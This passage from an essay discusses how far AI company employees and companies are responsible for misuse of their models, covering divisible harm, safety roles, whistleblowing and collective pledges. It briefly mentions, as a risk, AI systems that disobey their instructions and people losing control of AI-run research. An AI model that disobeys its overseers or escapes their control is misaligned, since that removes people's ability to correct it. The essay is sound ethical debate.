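| Open weights | The kinds of misuse, but rarely the misuser | A great deal before release, very little afterwards | Falls mostly on the decision to publish |
| Model that a government wants | That its own government may demand uses it opposes | Set conditions or refuse, at a price | Shared for uses it accepts, much less for uses it is forced to allow |

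A company that has published its model's weights can't excuse later misuse by saying there is nothing more it can do. As Grodzinsky and colleagues said of open-source developers, it could control whether to publish. This table might still lead a company to give up control, since a host has to answer for its customers every day.

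## What the duty asks of an employee and of a company

Suppose the case for refusing applies to a particular company, so it ought not to build its next model. The company acts only through its staff, but most of them have no say in what it builds. It isn't obvious that the company's duty to abstain also requires its accountant and its server engineers to resign.

### Many hands

In a 1980 article about government officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of deciding whom to blame when many officials contribute to a bad policy. Thompson preferred to ask what each person had contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently. If we instead blame whoever is at the top, we overlook that senior officials inherit routines they didn't design and depend on what their subordinates tell them. Blaming everyone equally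 treats an official who fought the policy like one who pushed it through.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum found the same problem in computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. The software had errors, and the manufacturer had removed hardware locks used in earlier machines, tested the machine poorly, and been slow to believe the first reports. Blaming only the programmer would have been unfair, but when so many people contribute to a harm, it is easy to blame nobody.

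Misuse adds one more person to the chain of responsibility. An engineer who made a model faster can blame the managers who released it. The managers can blame the safety team that approved the release, and the safety team can blame the criminal who misused the model. Each employee can also say that their own part was negligible.

Glover's principle of divisibility is a reply to that last excuse. Under it, each employee is responsible for a share of the harm, just as each of his bean bandits is responsible for one villager's lunch. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has 2,000 employees and its model does 10,000 units of harm after subtracting the benefits. An equal share is 5 units each. If a unit is one serious injury, each employee is responsible for five, and nobody would call that negligible if one employee had caused all five alone.

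The engineer's mistake is to compare her share with the total. According to Pomona College's notes, Glover called this a "size illusion". Someone who says a donation won't end a famine is right, but would often be wrong to conclude that it won't make a significant difference to anyone.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) quotes an anonymous adviser whose argument invites the same mistake. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher making AI more capable would add only one part in 6,000 to that work. The adviser thought that what the researcher learned could help AI safety by much more than this. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fraction alone, because one six-thousandth of a disaster that kills six million people is a thousand deaths. The adviser did say that the argument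 doesn't work for large companies or funders.

Divisibility is a reply to "my part is tiny", but not to "they would have hired someone else". If the replacement is just as good, the engineer's resignation leaves the harm at 10,000 units. If the replacement would do 10% less, resigning prevents half a unit. A strict consequentialist cares about that half unit rather than the engineer's full share of 5. For someone like Kutz, who thinks that taking part in a wrong makes us accountable for it, the full share is closer to what matters, though he wouldn't need a number.

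Equal shares are also crude, because an executive who decides to release a model contributes far more than a receptionist. The table divides the same 10,000 units by role, again with invented figures.

| Role | People | Harm from the group | Share for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives who decide what to release | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Researchers and engineers who build the models | 480 | 6,000 | 12.5 |
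| Everyone else | 1,500 | 2,000 | About 1.3 |

An equal share of 5 is a twentieth of the executive's figure and nearly four times the receptionist's. Even these shares leave out differences in what people know. Two researchers may do identical work when only one of them has read the test results showing that the model helps attackers. Parfit would add that blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. The shares still show that a small fraction can be a serious harm, and that the duty to abstain falls mainly on people who build models or decide what happens to them. A receptionist with no savings and few other offers has a much better excuse for staying than a researcher whom every rival would hire.

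### Safety staff

Some employees are there to reduce the harm, although the table treats everyone as adding to it. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document describing how its model Claude should behave. He thinks the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that outcome, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

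Carlsmith accepts that an employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is doing, so if it does more harm than good, the typical employee will too. But a particular role may have the opposite effect. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think his decision to work there depends on this, because he knows safety researchers at organisations he trusts much less and thinks they are right to be there.

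Suppose a safety researcher joins the company in the table. Her reputation helps it recruit staff and reassure customers, which adds 2 units of harm, but her work prevents 6. She reduces net harm by 4 units, even though the company shouldn't be building the model. These figures would be hard to estimate in practice, because work that prevents misuse can also speed up a release. For example, while Anthropic's general releases are on hold until its misuse classifiers improve, an engineer who improves them makes each model safer but also lets the company release the next one sooner.

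Carlsmith raised the objection to his own job that better instructions won't help with most of the danger he worries about, because it comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions. The objection is weaker for misuse, where the usual problem is a system that obeys the wrong person. A document that specifies whom a model should refuse, and when, addresses that problem directly.

He also thought that good results might not be enough, since a deontologist could still ask whether the job was permissible. He had a fairly strong intuition that it is permissible for at least some of the people he knows, but that won't persuade anyone who has the opposite intuition. A better answer might be that the safety researcher's own task isn't the wrongful one. But if the company can't release the model until she approves it, her task is part of the release.

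One of Carlsmith's online critics thought his essay made a complete case against working at Anthropic and then concluded the opposite. The critic found his answers much weaker than the objections, and said he had ignored an obvious alternative, working for a treaty to restrain Anthropic and its competitors. Another reader answered that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently.

Carlsmith had in fact argued that people inside a company can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. But the critic was right to ask about alternatives. Carlsmith said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and that he wouldn't explain his thinking on this in the essay, so readers can't check the comparison that may matter most.

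A second critic asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic. Someone whose work may show that a model is unsafe to release shouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly for his own freedom and his family, but said he might give them up later. An Anthropic employee said he had never noticed his own shares affecting his decisions, and another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them.

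Other critics reject safety jobs at these companies more generally. One tells every software engineer who asks about working at a frontier company not to, because such companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable. Another warns that employees' views change so gradually that they don't notice. That warning is hard for an employee to rebut, since someone whose judgment had changed this way would feel just as confident as before.

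### Inside or outside

Philosophers of technology call a more general version of this problem the AI ethicist's dilemma. Someone who discovers that the industry is doing serious harm can often do the most about it by using the industry's own money, access and platforms. But using them may strengthen the industry and make it look more open to criticism than it is. An environmentalist faces a similar choice when an oil company offers them a job that comes with a car and the use of its private jet.

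Working outside also has a drawback, because critics may keep a clear conscience but change nothing if nobody in power listens to them. Timnit Gebru tried working inside, co-leading Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. She then founded an independent research institute.

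One way to decide whether to work at a company is to imagine challenging it, first internally and then in public, and consider whether it would listen, do nothing or punish the person who spoke. An employee who expects punishment has less influence than her job title suggests. The philosophers who described the dilemma favour a mix of insiders and outsiders, with governments limiting the companies' power. That mix is sensible for a movement, but each person still has to decide which job to take.

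80,000 Hours gives more specific advice, though its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. It guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is good however irresponsible the company is, but that working in its communications department isn't. Most jobs mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. It advises against taking these jobs, including those in sales and human resources, unless people trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about them.

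It also says the replaceability argument "isn't that strong". A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next applicant, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably means extra work gets done. Even if the work would get done anyway, there is "a strong common-sense moral case" against doing it oneself. That reason doesn't depend on results, which is striking from a charity that usually compares careers by how much good they do.

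The advice last had a major revision in August 2024, so some of its judgments about particular companies are out of date. But the 80,000 Hours job board still follows it. In November 2026 the board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security.

### Between building and quitting

An employee with doubts can also stay and refuse certain tasks. She might decline to prepare a model's weights for publication but continue to work on its medical uses. This should appeal to deontologists who think we are responsible mainly for what we do ourselves, though Kutz would still consider her part of the larger project. It usually appeals less to consequentialists, because a colleague may do the task instead.

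Refusals can have more effect when many employees refuse together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. The protest changed what the company did for several years, which had some value for employees who didn't want to take part. But other companies continued the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

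An employee also has to notice when her tasks change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that people who apply for jobs reducing catastrophic risks try out for other roles instead. Someone who joins to prevent misuse may be working on making the product faster two years later, without having decided to switch.

Warning the public is riskier. Hinton and Coxon both resigned before they spoke out, and people who stay have more to lose. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, they denied leaking anything to the press and said they had worked with outside safety organisations in ways the company had treated as normal. They thought their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*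 (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides may be partly right. The three may have broken a rule, and their former colleagues may still have become more afraid to raise concerns. The letter asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside organisations. That request is reasonable whatever the three did, because employees who don't know what the rules allow will probably say less than they're allowed to.

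SB 53, the California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. It doesn't give them a general right to tell a newspaper. Deontologists will disagree about whether they may tell one anyway, because an employee has promised to keep her employer's secrets and may also have a duty to warn people whose lives are at risk. A promise to keep product plans secret seems much weaker than a stranger's claim not to die in an attack the company foresaw. Virtue ethicists would admire the courage of an employee who speaks out, but would expect her to check her facts first and reveal no more than necessary.

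A company that accepts its responsibility for misuse shouldn't give employees a financial reason to withhold such warnings. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and Anthropic once had secret agreements of the same kind. Both have abandoned the practice. High pay can have a similar effect without any agreement, especially when employees receive their shares gradually and lose the rest if they leave.

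That is one reason to set the conditions for leaving in advance. An employee might write down that she will resign if her company publishes the weights of a model that its own tests show would help someone make a biological weapon. She could give copies to friends who don't work in AI. She could also live on much less than her salary and save the rest, so that she can afford to resign. Virtue ethicists have the most reason to favour setting conditions in advance, because it keeps her from explaining away each new problem.

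Carlsmith's conditions are less definite. He said he would consider it a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted, and that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he would admit it and leave. He doesn't explain in his essay how anyone would recognise when Anthropic should drop out of the race.

Karnofsky has defended this kind of vagueness. Speaking for himself, he told Wiblin that he couldn't name a level of capability at which he would stop. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he wouldn't want to be part of it. In less clear cases he would ask what stopping would achieve, since the world might take the warning seriously or might laugh and carry on. A consequentialist can hardly object to that question. But a person who promises to leave only when leaving would do enough good still decides for herself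 when that is, so the promise won't restrain her much when she is tempted to stay.

Acting jointly deals with the substitute more directly. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down later, in case that becomes necessary. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes it as urging the government to slow AI down, but as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, it doesn't call on anyone to pause or slow down now.

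The statement is mostly about AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, and the danger that people will lose control of the results. Some signatories mention misuse in their personal comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that new models were raising the stakes of misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks, and that efforts to reduce these risks might not keep up.

The signatories accept that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The replaceability argument has the same premise, but they use it to argue for an agreement rather than for continuing to build. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, however, and an employee probably takes little risk by signing something her chief executive has also signed. The statement also doesn't commit anyone to refuse work, so signing it is weak evidence of what these people would do if their employers disagreed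 with them.

AI staff can act together against the people running their company, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The episode shows that a company can't treat all its staff as replaceable at once. It doesn't suggest that they would be equally united in favour of holding a model back, because they were acting to restore a chief executive and many had a financial interest in the company's success.

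Employees could use the same power for restraint by making a conditional pledge. Suppose the company in the table could quickly replace 50 of its 480 researchers, but not 300. Each researcher might promise not to work on publishing a dangerous model's weights, but only if 299 others promise the same. Nobody has to refuse until 300 have signed, and by then the company can't quickly replace them all. Consequentialists have good reason to prefer this to resigning one at a time. Deontologists can add that once the pledge takes effect, a signer who keeps working on the release is taking unfair advantage of the others.

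Companies can make conditional promises too. A company that says it builds only because its rivals do could name those rivals, announce what it would stop doing if they stopped, and explain how it would check. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came close to this when he commented on the July statement that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. A sincere company would lose very little by making such a promise if its rivals refused, and the promise would make it harder for them to say that nobody else was willing to stop.
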